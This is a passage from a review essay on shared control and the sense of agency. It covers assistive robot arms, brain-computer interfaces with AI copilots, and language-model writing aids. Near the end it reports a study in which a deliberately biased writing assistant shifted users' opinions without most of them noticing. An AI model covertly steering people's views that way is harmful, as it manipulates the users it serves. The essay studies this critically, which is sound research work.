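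Lower agency ratings do not necessarily mean people want less help. In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that set α and asked them to grasp a thin bottle and a golf ball on a tee. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average α was at or close to 0.5. In 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7%, 0.

The dial also started every trial at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials it did not move during the reach. Some participants may have liked an even split, and others may have found it too much trouble to turn a dial while steering. Collier and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias from the starting value and the extra mental effort of using the dial.

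Participants used full automation about four times as often as no automation, although it had made them feel much less in control in the first part of the study. Some were apparently willing to give up a sense of control to make grasping easier. But each person contributed eight trials, so a few people who strongly preferred full automation could account for much of the difference.

Gopinath and colleagues let users adjust how the robot's help depended on its confidence. The settings were the confidence at which the robot started to assist, the confidence at which it gave the most help, and the maximum value of α. Thirteen uninjured people and four with spinal cord injuries steered a robot arm towards one of two objects while the software inferred which one they wanted. After trying several preset levels, they asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" help until they were satisfied.

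Each participant did this for two tasks, which produced 34 final settings. With seven of these settings, the task took clearly longer than at the maximum preset level. With 14, participants switched more often between joystick modes, each of which controls only some of the arm's movements. Participants had already tried the maximum level, so some seem to have knowingly accepted worse performance in return for more control.

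On the second task, the uninjured participants reduced the assistance and their performance got worse, while those with injuries increased it and improved. Four people are too few to establish a general difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that healthy students' preferences apply to people who depend on a robotic arm every day.

Setting the assistance level also gives users actual control that their rating of a single reach may not reflect. Someone who chooses a high α has little influence over the details of the movement but has decided how much influence to keep. This choice is less valuable if the level is hard to adjust or if people don't understand what they are giving up.

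### What people with disabilities prefer

Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, tested a robotic arm with 12 people on two kitchen tasks, getting a drink and making popcorn. In the assisted mode, participants used a joystick to move the arm near an object. When the arm's camera recognised a tag on the object, a circle appeared on a touchscreen, and participants tapped it to start an automatic movement such as grasping a cup. The system proposed an action based on where participants had steered the arm, but they decided whether to start it.

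Assistance made the tasks much less demanding. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the median score fell from 40.4 to 22.5 for the drink task and from 50.4 to 24.6 for the popcorn task. Assistance also made some steps more likely to succeed. Participants opened the cabinet within the five-minute limit in over 90% of assisted trials, compared with only 39% of manual trials.

Even so, only six participants preferred the assisted mode, while five preferred manual control and one liked both. Those who preferred manual control mentioned flexibility, a greater sense of control, and the chance to improve their own skill, and some had tried to "beat" the automatic system. Those who preferred assistance valued the reduced effort, especially when they were tired or distracted. Some participants wanted to combine the two by steering close to an object themselves and leaving the precise work to the software.

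The order of the trials may have influenced these preferences. Participants always used the assisted mode first, so they had already practised the tasks when they tried manual control. The order was fixed because an earlier version with a random order and longer sessions had exhausted people. Participants were also new to robot arms. One expected the novelty of manual control to wear off, and could imagine using the automatic mode to get a drink for a guest. Styler and colleagues also cite a study by Gervasi and colleagues in which people felt less in control when they did not start the task themselves, but came to prefer automatic starts once they were familiar with the robot.

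The cabinet door shows the difference between manual control and actual control. People who worked manually commanded every movement but could not open the door in most trials. The assistance made the outcome depend more on what they wanted, so it increased their actual control. It helped only with tagged objects, and only when the software could find a path. Some participants preferred manual control because it still worked when the automation failed.

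Research on robot-assisted feeding also suggests that people with disabilities prefer to keep some control rather than automate as much as possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) studied the preferences of people with mobility impairments. According to Collier and colleagues, participants tended to prefer modes that required more effort but gave them more control. *SARI* (2022) cites the same study as evidence that disabled adults prefer shared autonomy to either full automation or full manual control. Both summaries can be right if participants most liked an intermediate mode that took more effort than full automation.

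### Preferences for robots at home

The robots in these studies performed one short task at a time while the user watched. *Preserving Sense of Agency* asked about robots that could water plants, feed a dog or fetch medicine, sometimes while the user was out. Its participants, all aged 18 to 34, read descriptions of four robots, without using them, and rated how much agency they would feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statistical model predicts 3.4 for a robot that the user controls remotely and 2.5 for one that learns from the user's demonstrations. It predicts 1.5 for a fully autonomous robot and, unless the user trusts the operator, 1.4 for one that a professional operates remotely.

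These ratings may not depend only on who programs or operates the robot, because the robots also differed in other ways. In the descriptions, users could use a controller to take over the robot that learned from demonstrations, and the fully autonomous robot might do chores without a command if it perceived a need. The autonomous robot's low rating could therefore reflect a dislike of robots that infer what people want and act unasked, as well as a dislike of the manufacturer's programming.

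Preferences also depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants tended to favour the robots that worked on their own. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to control the robot themselves. People may want actual control when a mistake would be serious, but some participants worried about how well they could operate a robot remotely.

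### How users adapt to assistance

Most systems that infer goals assume that people steer the same way with assistance as without it. The likelihood in Bayes' rule usually describes how someone with a particular goal would push the joystick if the robot simply followed their commands. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption in two experiments.

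In the first, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving spiked ball into bubbles on a screen. They played without help, with equal blending (α = 0.5) and with the software fully controlling the ball's movement (α = 1). In the last condition, the keys affected only the software's estimate of which bubble the player wanted. Players popped more bubbles at each higher level of help, but their descriptions of what they were doing changed.

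| Theme in players' answers (out of 24) | No help | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With equal blending, many players steered towards a group of bubbles and left the precise movements to the software. At α = 1, some pressed keys at random or did almost nothing. Key recordings confirmed that their behaviour had changed. These answers suggest that players felt less in control even though their performance improved greatly, but they are not agency ratings. Some players may also have given up the influence they still had because they didn't realise that their keys could change the software's guess.

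This makes inference harder, because the assistance changes the signal that the program uses to decide how to assist. If someone holds down the left key because pressing any key seems to work, a program designed for normal steering will treat this as evidence that they want a bubble on the left. When a player aims at a cluster with no particular bubble in mind, the program may still select one as the goal.

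In the second experiment, 30 passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a robot arm. The software had no information about the cups and pulled the arm towards three false goals. At α = 0.5, participants still succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts (35%). Those who did badly then tried an easier version, with a slower arm and α = 0.2, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five best performers moved to a faster arm with α = 0.8 and succeeded in 10 of 20. Everyone picked up a cup at least once, and participants did slightly better in later attempts at each level.

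Participants therefore kept some actual control even when the software's guess could not be right, some by finding positions where their push balanced the software's pull. But the experiment had no condition without the misleading help, so it can't show how much control they lost. The task was also simple enough to learn in a few minutes, and most participants were students.

Compensating in this way can mislead the software further. To hold the gripper still above a cup at α = 0.5, the user has to push away from the software's false goal as hard as the software pulls towards it. A program that assumes users steer towards their goal will infer from that push that the goal is on the far side of the cup. Some participants also moved the joystick just to see how the arm would respond, and a program could mistake this for steering towards a goal.

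One solution is to include adaptation in the robot's model of the user. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) developed a robot that tries to guide people towards an effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, while keeping their trust. This may improve the team's performance, but trust is not evidence of control. Someone can trust a robot even if they gave up their preferred plan because it kept steering towards another one.

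### Showing users the robot's guess

Users would not have to work out what the robot has inferred if the robot displayed it. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues tested a screen that showed the probability the robot assigned to each possible goal. They compared the screen with no display in two studies, one online with 25 people and one with ten people using a real robot arm. In both, people gave less input when they could see the probabilities. The ten who used the real arm also preferred to have the display.

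Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to intervene when the display shows a wrong guess and more likely to let go when it shows a correct one. This makes sense, because a user who wants the fork and sees "spoon: 80%" can respond before the arm has moved far. However, the statistical tests they report compare total input with and without the display and do not separately test how people responded to wrong guesses. Total input was lower with the display, which is good evidence that people handed over more of the work but does not establish that they corrected more mistakes.

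The researchers then changed the inference rule to account for this behaviour. In their model, each push has a cost to the user, and the robot considers a goal less likely if the push would be costly for someone with that goal. The usual cost is

cost = change in distance to the goal + size of the push

When the robot displays its guess, the new rule multiplies the size of the user's push by the probability the robot has assigned to each goal. A push therefore counts more heavily against a goal the robot already considers likely, because a user with that goal could have let the robot continue.

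For example, suppose the display shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, and the user makes a push of size 1 that brings the arm no closer to one than to the other. Under the usual rule, this push does not change the probabilities. Under the new rule, the push has a cost of 0.8 if the user wants the fork but only 0.2 if they want the spoon. If the probability of a push falls exponentially with its cost (with the model's sensitivity parameter set to 1), the robot treats this push as a sign of disagreement and lowers the fork's probability to about 69%.

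Twelve people tried the new method on three kitchen tasks, along with the standard method with and without a display. The new method required the least input, and participants rated it best for ease of control and for predicting their goals. This eases the worry, raised by Wegner's account, that a display would weaken people's sense of control. But participants rated how easy the robot was to control, which is not quite the same as whether they felt they had caused its movements.

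The method also increases α, up to a set maximum, for as long as the user leaves the joystick alone. This works well for someone who has read the display and agrees with it. But the robot receives the same input from a user who has looked away or whose hand is too tired to push, so it takes over more of the movement in those cases too.

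## Studies of movement controlled through brain-computer interfaces

When a robot arm goes the wrong way, someone using a joystick can compare its movement with the push they remember making, but someone using a brain-computer interface (BCI) has much less to compare it with. In most of the studies below, people wore EEG electrodes and imagined or attempted a movement, such as clenching the left hand. Software called a decoder learned to identify the movement from the EEG signals and turned its estimate into a command.

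When users only imagine a movement, no sensation from muscles or skin confirms it. EEG is also so noisy that the decoder often mistakes one movement for another. If the cursor goes right when the user wanted left, the user can't easily tell whether they imagined the movement badly, the decoder misread it, or an assistive program overrode it. Researchers can therefore alter the link between brain activity and result without users noticing, and users can easily misjudge how much control they have.

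### Judging control by watching the cursor

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. An arrow showed which way to move it. The researchers then delayed the cursor's response, reversed its direction, or made it move randomly. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

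| What the cursor did | Did brain activity determine its movement? | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the decoder at once | Yes | 84% |
| Followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late | Yes, after a delay | 58% |
| Moved opposite to the decoded direction | Yes, in reverse | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | No | 39% |

Delays of up to a second did not significantly change participants' sense of agency over the cursor, although delays of 150–300 ms can weaken it for ordinary hand movements. Evans and colleagues think the most likely reason is that EEG control is already slow and unreliable. Their software averaged the signal over a second, so participants had never experienced prompt control of the cursor.

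Participants' answers depended most on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction of the arrow. They became more likely to say yes than no once it did so for roughly 62–68% of a trial, and this threshold was about the same when the cursor moved at random. Decoder accuracy explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. These results favour the ideomotor model, which is based on comparing the result with the goal, over the comparator model.

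However, the decoder's output is a poor record of the brain's command. Participants imagined the hand they were told to, and the decoder was right about 77–82% of the time in every condition. Much of the variation in its accuracy was probably noise that participants could not have sensed. The brain may still have made a prediction that the electrodes did not pick up.

The reversed trials show how much felt control can differ from actual control. The cursor depended on brain activity as much as in the normal trials, and participants could have steered it correctly by imagining the other hand. But they were told to keep imagining the hand shown by the arrow, so they had no chance to discover this. They reported control no more often than when the cursor moved at random, unaffected by what they imagined.

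### False feedback

Other researchers have made a BCI appear to work better than it did. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of these experiments. Vlek and colleagues found that people felt agency without having any control. Bashford and Mehring gave participants an 80% success rate unrelated to their brain activity. The movement on the screen could come up to three seconds away from the attempt that seemed to cause it, but participants still tended to credit themselves.

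False successes can also increase people's sense of control over a system that partly works. In an experiment by Alimardani and colleagues, people rated their agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when the BCI responded to 80% of their attempts, and at 4.6 when added false successes brought the rate to 90%. An assistive program that completes failed attempts could have the same effect, even if it has no evidence of what the user wants.

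Motivation is important in stroke rehabilitation, where patients repeat the same imagined movement many times, and flattering feedback might help sustain it. But Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup found that such feedback improved performance only for people who were doing badly, while people who already had good control got worse. A user who can't tell a real success from a false one has less information about which way of imagining the movement works.

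Ziadeh and colleagues also tested whether the appearance of the device affects how much control users feel. They asked 22 able-bodied students to pop a balloon in virtual reality by imagining closing a hand. In one condition, participants saw a virtual hand close, and in the other, they saw two blocks move together. The BCI worked about equally well in both. Participants felt much more strongly that the hand belonged to them than that the blocks did, and a stronger feeling of ownership was associated with a stronger sense of agency after the researchers accounted for performance. A designer could therefore make users feel more in control by making the device look more like a hand, without giving them any more influence over it.

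### Pressing a key with a robotic hand

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, tested whether the lack of bodily sensation weakens felt control even when a BCI works well. Participants pressed a key either with their own finger or with a robotic hand that responded to imagined movement. A tone followed after a varying delay, which they estimated. In the first of two studies, with 27 people in the analysis, the average estimates did not differ between the two hands. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the missing sensation did not appear to reduce the sense of agency.

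However, estimates for the two hands differed at the shortest and longest delays, and these differences cancelled out in the average. At the shortest delay, participants' estimates averaged 210 ms with their own hand and 290 ms with the robotic one. At the longest, they averaged 624 ms and 541 ms. Participants seem to have judged time less precisely with the robotic hand, much as Woolford and Suzuki's participants did when they shared control of a cursor. Everyone also used their own hand first and was more tired when they used the robotic one.

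Participants rated their control on each trial only for the robotic hand, so we can't tell whether they felt equally in control of both. These ratings were unrelated to the time estimates, which is one more reason not to treat the estimates as a measure of felt control.

Participants whose imagined movements the decoder classified more accurately rated their control higher, although nobody had told them their scores. This is compatible with the finding by Evans and colleagues that decoder accuracy hardly mattered once they accounted for what people saw. The robotic hand always did what the decoder told it to do, so participants with a better decoder could see the hand move when they wanted it to. Improving the decoder can make people feel more in control by giving them more control, which false feedback cannot do.

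### A participant with an implanted interface

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a man with tetraplegia who had 96 electrodes implanted in the hand area of his motor cortex. When he attempted a movement, a decoder triggered a sleeve that electrically stimulated his muscles, opening or closing his hand. He could not see his hand, but he saw a virtual one in the same place.

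The researchers could make either hand perform the opposite of the decoded movement. He consistently said that he had generated the movement when both hands matched the decoded one, and that he had not when both did the opposite. When only one matched, his answers were mixed, and it made little difference whether the match was in what he saw or in what the sleeve made his hand do. Vision may therefore have dominated in the EEG cursor experiment partly because participants had no other feedback.

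In these conflicting trials, he was more likely to say yes if a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second was at a particular point in its cycle about a quarter of a second before his hand moved. He could not yet have seen or felt the result, so this is evidence that the feeling of control does not depend only on judging the outcome afterwards.

A related pattern appeared in 30 healthy people who used EEG to try to close a virtual hand. The analysis covered only the two-thirds of trials in which the BCI was, unknown to participants, a sham. In those trials, the rhythm was related to how much agency people felt over a hand they were not controlling. An assistive device that monitored this rhythm might detect when its user feels in control, but it could not use the rhythm to determine whether that feeling is accurate.

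### Copilots that infer the target

The studies so far manipulated feedback or compared devices. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to make a weak EEG signal more useful by adding programs that infer the user's goal, which they call AI copilots. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* describes an early version of the work, which they published in a journal in 2025. They tested three healthy people and a man whose legs were completely paralysed. He attempted to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or stayed still, and the decoder translated these into left, right, up and down.

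In the cursor task, he had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot received the decoded velocity and the cursor's position, but not the identity of the target. It used these to estimate a probability for each possible target, and each target attracted the cursor with strength proportional to its probability. The researchers had trained the copilot by reinforcement learning on simulated cursors, rewarding it for moving them towards the right target, so it did not need large amounts of brain data.

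The man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with the copilot, according to *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, Scimex's summary of the published paper. (The figure was 4.3 in the 2024 version.) Most of the benefit came at the end of the movement. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time participants took to first touch a target, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

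The second copilot worked with a robot arm and used a camera to find blocks and the crosses to put them on. The user steered the arm over the table, and the copilot picked up any block within 2.54 cm of the arm and put it down when the arm came that close to a cross. Without the copilot, the user had to hold the arm steady near a block for four seconds to trigger a grasp.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man moved four blocks to their places in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports that in a simpler task, moving one named block to one named cross, he succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10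 of 32 with it.

The researchers measured success, time and movement path. They did not report measuring the man's sense of control, so the study cannot show whether he felt that he or the copilot had moved the blocks. Lee and colleagues warn, however, that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

### How help can add control

The arm results are still evidence about actual control, because the copilot did not know which block and cross the researchers had named. If it had moved blocks at random, it would have got both right about once in 16 trials, or twice in 32. The man succeeded ten times, so his brain activity almost certainly influenced which block went where. Without the copilot, he failed with every block he was asked to move.

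More assistance therefore gave him more actual control, as it did for the wheelchair users who mostly failed to open a cabinet under manual control. The copilot handled the grasp, for which the decoder had no separate command, while he chose the block.

The same copilot also prevented users from holding the arm just above a block without picking it up, and made it hard to pass over one block on the way to another. An early version of the program, which also used the direction of the decoded movement, once picked up the wrong block after failing to pick up the right one. The copilot can only help with goals it can recognise. Lee and colleagues say that for a task without clear goals, such as drawing freely, their system would revert to an ordinary BCI.

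The cursor results are slightly weaker evidence of actual control than the arm results. Passing over a wrong target did not end the trial, so a copilot could sometimes have succeeded by trying several targets. A more direct test would be to replay the same brain signals with different copilots and compare the results.

### Three levels of autonomy in a simulated kitchen

In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of help and measured how much control participants felt they had. They asked 30 healthy adults, working in pairs and each with a robot in a simulated kitchen, to serve themselves an assigned meal and drink within ten minutes.

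At the lowest level of autonomy, users drove the robot by looking at parts of the screen, selected objects with their gaze, and used imagined hand movements to choose between two actions. With shared autonomy, they looked at a destination and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they used imagined movements to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest. At every level, they could clench their jaw to reject the decoder's choice and switch to the alternative.

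| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded (out of 15) | 2 (13%) | 12 (80%) | 10 (67%) |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining failures, with a wrong item delivered | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average time to complete the task | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |

The last kind of failure, a wrong item, matters for actual control because the pair gets something that one of them did not ask for, whereas a pair that runs out of time gets nothing. Every failure under full automation was of this kind. The difference in success between shared autonomy and full automation was not statistically significant, but the researchers have a plausible explanation for it. Full automation relied on the EEG decoder to identify the meal, and in offline tests the decoder was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.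 With shared autonomy, users had already picked out the object with their eyes, so a decoding error could do less harm.

At 59% accuracy, a pair would make all four of its choices correctly only about 12% of the time (0.59⁴). Pairs actually did so 67% of the time, probably because the software waited for three identical readings in a row and because users could correct it by clenching their jaws, which the system detected with 96% accuracy. Much of the users' control over the robot may therefore have come from jaw clenches rather than from brain signals.

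A system that also considered the user's habits could remove this control, as in the earlier example of the two cups. The signal is so noisy that even a weak habit would outweigh it. If the system weighed the habit against a single reading that is right 59% of the time, someone who wants pasta three days in five would get it every day, unless they could reject it.

### Did shared autonomy preserve agency?

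Douglas and colleagues write in their abstract that shared autonomy "preserved user agency", but the evidence for this is weak. Participants filled in a questionnaire that separately scored positive agency (the sense of being in control) and negative agency (the sense of being helpless). Positive agency differed across the three levels overall (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference closest to significance was between shared autonomy and full automation, with shared autonomy scoring higher (p = 0.065). Negative agency did not differ significantly across the levels.

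Shared autonomy also did not differ significantly from assisted teleoperation, but this does not show that the two were equal. Most pairs failed at teleoperation, and people tend to feel less in control when they fail, so failure may have lowered their scores even if steering the robot themselves raised them. The levels also used different inputs, because full automation did not use the eye tracker. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to this particular combination of devices and do not show that shared autonomy is better in general.

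Participants generally preferred full automation, which they found easier and less demanding, although they wanted more feedback and the ability to step in. By contrast, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which people preferred more control over a BCI even though a high degree of autonomy could perform better.

### From healthy volunteers to patients

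Some findings from healthy people seem to carry over to people with paralysis. The man with the implant accepted matching movements as his own and rejected opposite ones, as the healthy participants mostly did in the cursor experiment.

Healthy and paralysed users have different bodily experiences, however. A healthy person who imagines clenching a hand can feel it lying still, which contradicts what the screen shows. A person with paralysis may actually try to move and feel nothing, or feel the hand move because of electrical stimulation. The healthy participants in the copilot study moved their hands and feet instead of imagining it, so they had bodily evidence of their commands that the paralysed man lacked. Even if they had rated how much control they felt, their ratings would have been weak evidence about his experience.

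The benefits may also vary more between patients than the successful case suggests. Lee and colleagues tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each but did not continue, because the decoder could not reliably distinguish their attempted leg movements. Other movements might have worked better for them. On one day when the man who took part had strong phantom pain, the researchers could not train a good decoder. A copilot needs some signal from the user to infer a goal. Without that signal, it can still complete a task, but the user has no influence over which one.

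In the kitchen study, participants' control depended on normal eye and jaw function. People with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the progressive paralysis that Douglas and colleagues had in mind, may lose the ability to clench their jaws, which volunteers used to correct the decoder. The same level of automation could therefore leave them with much less control. Implants that decode attempted speech can help some people who can no longer speak, but if a language model fills in the words, both their control and their authorship are in question.

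The volunteers' preferences are the hardest results to apply to people with severe impairments. The volunteers attempted the kitchen task only once at each level of autonomy, after a practice trial, and the meals were simulated. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people with severe impairments may value agency more than the volunteers did. That is plausible, but they might also be more tired and more willing to let the robot take over. Researchers would have to ask them, preferably after they had lived with both kinds of system and the robot had sometimes brought them the wrong meal.

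## Studies of writing and speech completed by language models

A language model that finishes a sentence may add facts or opinions that the writer did not have in mind. Writers who accept such a suggestion can ask whether the text feels like theirs, whether they would sign it, and whether its content came from them.

Researchers use ratings to measure psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. They also look at whom people name as the author. Determining who supplied each idea and sentence requires a record, because people remember this badly.

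### Less effort and less ownership

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write three professional texts of at least 200 words each. Without help, participants wrote an email proposing a business partnership. They then wrote a project proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona introduced as a style and tone coach. In the two assisted tasks, they clicked a button to see one suggested sentence, which they could accept or ignore. After each task, they rated from 1 to 7 how much ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection they felt. The average of the four ratings was their ownership score.

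| Compared with the unassisted email | Proposal with suggestions | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership (1–7) | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Workload (1–7) | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Judged quality (1–7) | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Share of the text from AI | 31% | 28% |

The help made writing easier and had little effect on its quality. People were more satisfied with the assisted texts but felt less ownership of them. Their ownership scores still averaged about 5.6 for the email and stayed above the middle of the scale in the other tasks.

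Each kind of help was used for a different genre, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of the task. People may feel more attached to a letter about themselves than to an email on behalf of an invented company. If so, the true loss for the cover letter was larger than 0.85. The study can't check this because nobody wrote a cover letter or a proposal without help.

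### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Half of the participants supplied a sample of their earlier writing, and the program personalised its suggestions using a language model's five-point summary of the sample's style. Zhang and colleagues report that personalisation raised ownership by 0.43 points, but this figure averages over all three tasks, including the email, which had no suggestions to personalise. Without personalisation, ownership was 1.15 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 1.23 points lower for the cover letter. With personalisation, it was 0.91 points lower for the proposal and 0.47 lower for the cover letter, and the cover letter difference was no longer statistically significant. Personalisation therefore seems to have helped mainly with the cover letter.

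Writers also accepted more text when it was in their own style. The AI's share rose by about five percentage points across the three tasks, which implies about seven in the two tasks that had suggestions. People felt more ownership of these texts even though they had written fewer of the words. This fits Wegner's theory that people take credit for results consistent with their own thoughts. *Who did it?* (Didion, Wolski and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding for pictures. People gave higher ratings of agency when an AI-generated image was closer to what they might have expected.

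However, the personalised group knew they had given the program a sample of their writing, and doing so could itself have made the text feel more like theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) controlled for this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. They collected writing from all 30 participants and told everyone that the AI had learned their style, but trained it for only half of them. The training had no detectable effect on ownership. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhang and colleagues found. Its participants also received whole postcards, whereas a single sentence in the wrong style may stand out more in someone's own draft.

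### Short suggestions, comments and editable assumptions

Zhang and colleagues recommend short suggestions, but they didn't compare lengths, because every suggestion was a single sentence. Their results suggest that keeping suggestions short is not enough to prevent a loss of ownership, though it may limit the loss. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews research in which suggesting whole paragraphs may have improved the writing but lowered ownership. It also reviews research in which people felt less ownership the less they wrote themselves.

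People can also put more of their own work into the instructions. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts for a story felt more ownership of it. This effect levelled off as the prompt approached the length of the story.

Lou and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the AI attaches comments to the relevant passages. They asked 22 people to revise essays that others had written for a college admissions test. Each participant revised two essays with a chatbot beside the document and two with the attached comments.

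On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I was in control of the revision" was 4.1 with the comments and 3.5 with the chatbot. The difference was larger when people rated whether they were the main contributor to the revision, with averages of 4.0 for the comments and 2.3 for the chatbot. These ratings seem to reflect how much people copied. When correcting grammar and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chatbot and 35 from the comments. One participant admitted to copying the chatbot's whole revised essay after reading it over.

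The comments were also more mentally demanding to work with, rated at 81 out of 100 for mental demand, compared with 52 for the chatbot. Lou and colleagues regard this effort as useful because people had to decide on each change. But the comments were also much shorter than the chatbot's answers, so the study doesn't show that attaching them to passages made the difference. And since participants weren't revising their own essays, the study is better evidence about control over a revision than about ownership of a text.

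Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, describe a program that makes images, videos and stories. Before generating anything, it shows users what it has inferred from their request and lets them change it. For example, if someone asks for a cat hosting a party, the program may add a patio, which the user can change or remove. It also asks multiple-choice questions that include the option "You Decide".

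Eight colleagues from the researchers' institution tried the system for half an hour and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change. Their ratings averaged 4.09 for agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, meaning their willingness to claim public credit. The study had no control group, and its sample was too small to establish any of these effects. But the order of the ratings makes sense, because choosing among a system's options gives people a say in the result without making the ideas theirs. One participant chose from so many options that they no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

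### Whose name goes on the text

Draxler and colleagues ran their first study in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Each participant produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one of three AI drafts, and used one AI draft unchanged. They then uploaded the cards to a website with a blank author field.

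Participants generally felt that the three AI-written cards belonged more to the AI than to them, but only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author of each card. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Being allowed to edit a card made participants feel more in control than choosing or simply receiving one, but did not significantly increase their sense of ownership.

Some participants left the AI out because they considered it a tool, and others because they thought a friend might be offended by a card they hadn't bothered to write. But much of the effect was probably due to the blank field, which didn't show people that they could credit the AI. In a second study, 96 people received finished cards and chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of these, 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with 23% for finished cards in the first study.

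The second study also told people that a human ghostwriter, Sasha, had written one of their cards, and 79 of the 96 credited the human. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a person, but the evidence is shaky. They report a test statistic of 31.9, but counts of 71 for the AI and 79 for the human could produce at most 8.

Later research supports the general pattern. According to Lou and colleagues, a 2025 study by He and colleagues found that people consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for its contributions. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted emails than of poems, and were willing to claim authorship of text they did not feel they owned. Claiming authorship of a text is therefore poor evidence that someone feels they own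 it, and neither shows where the content came from.

### Remembering whose idea it was

People can give accurate credit only if they remember who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for short ideas about problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants reread the sentences and said whether they had come up with each idea on their own or with AI support.

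| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants usually claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than chance. When the AI had written the sentence from a participant's idea, participants credited the AI with the idea about a third of the time. They saw the sentences but not the original ideas, so they may have used the wording to guess where each idea came from.

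This clue will often mislead people who ask a chatbot for ideas and write the text themselves. They may feel that the text is theirs, sign it, and sincerely but wrongly say that the ideas were theirs too. Such mistakes also make it hard to follow disclosure rules that ask writers to describe their use of AI weeks later. Participants overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly, and many writers therefore wouldn't realise that they needed to check.

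*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes a writing tool that increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by tracking which text came from the AI. This counts against the worry, suggested by Wegner's theory, that pointing out the AI's contribution would make people feel less responsible for the result.

### Suggestions that change opinions and style

AI suggestions can also influence the parts of a text that people write themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by independent judges, and the writers' own views, as measured in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *writing with ai help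 can shift your opinions* (2023), users were twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and most did not notice that it was biased.

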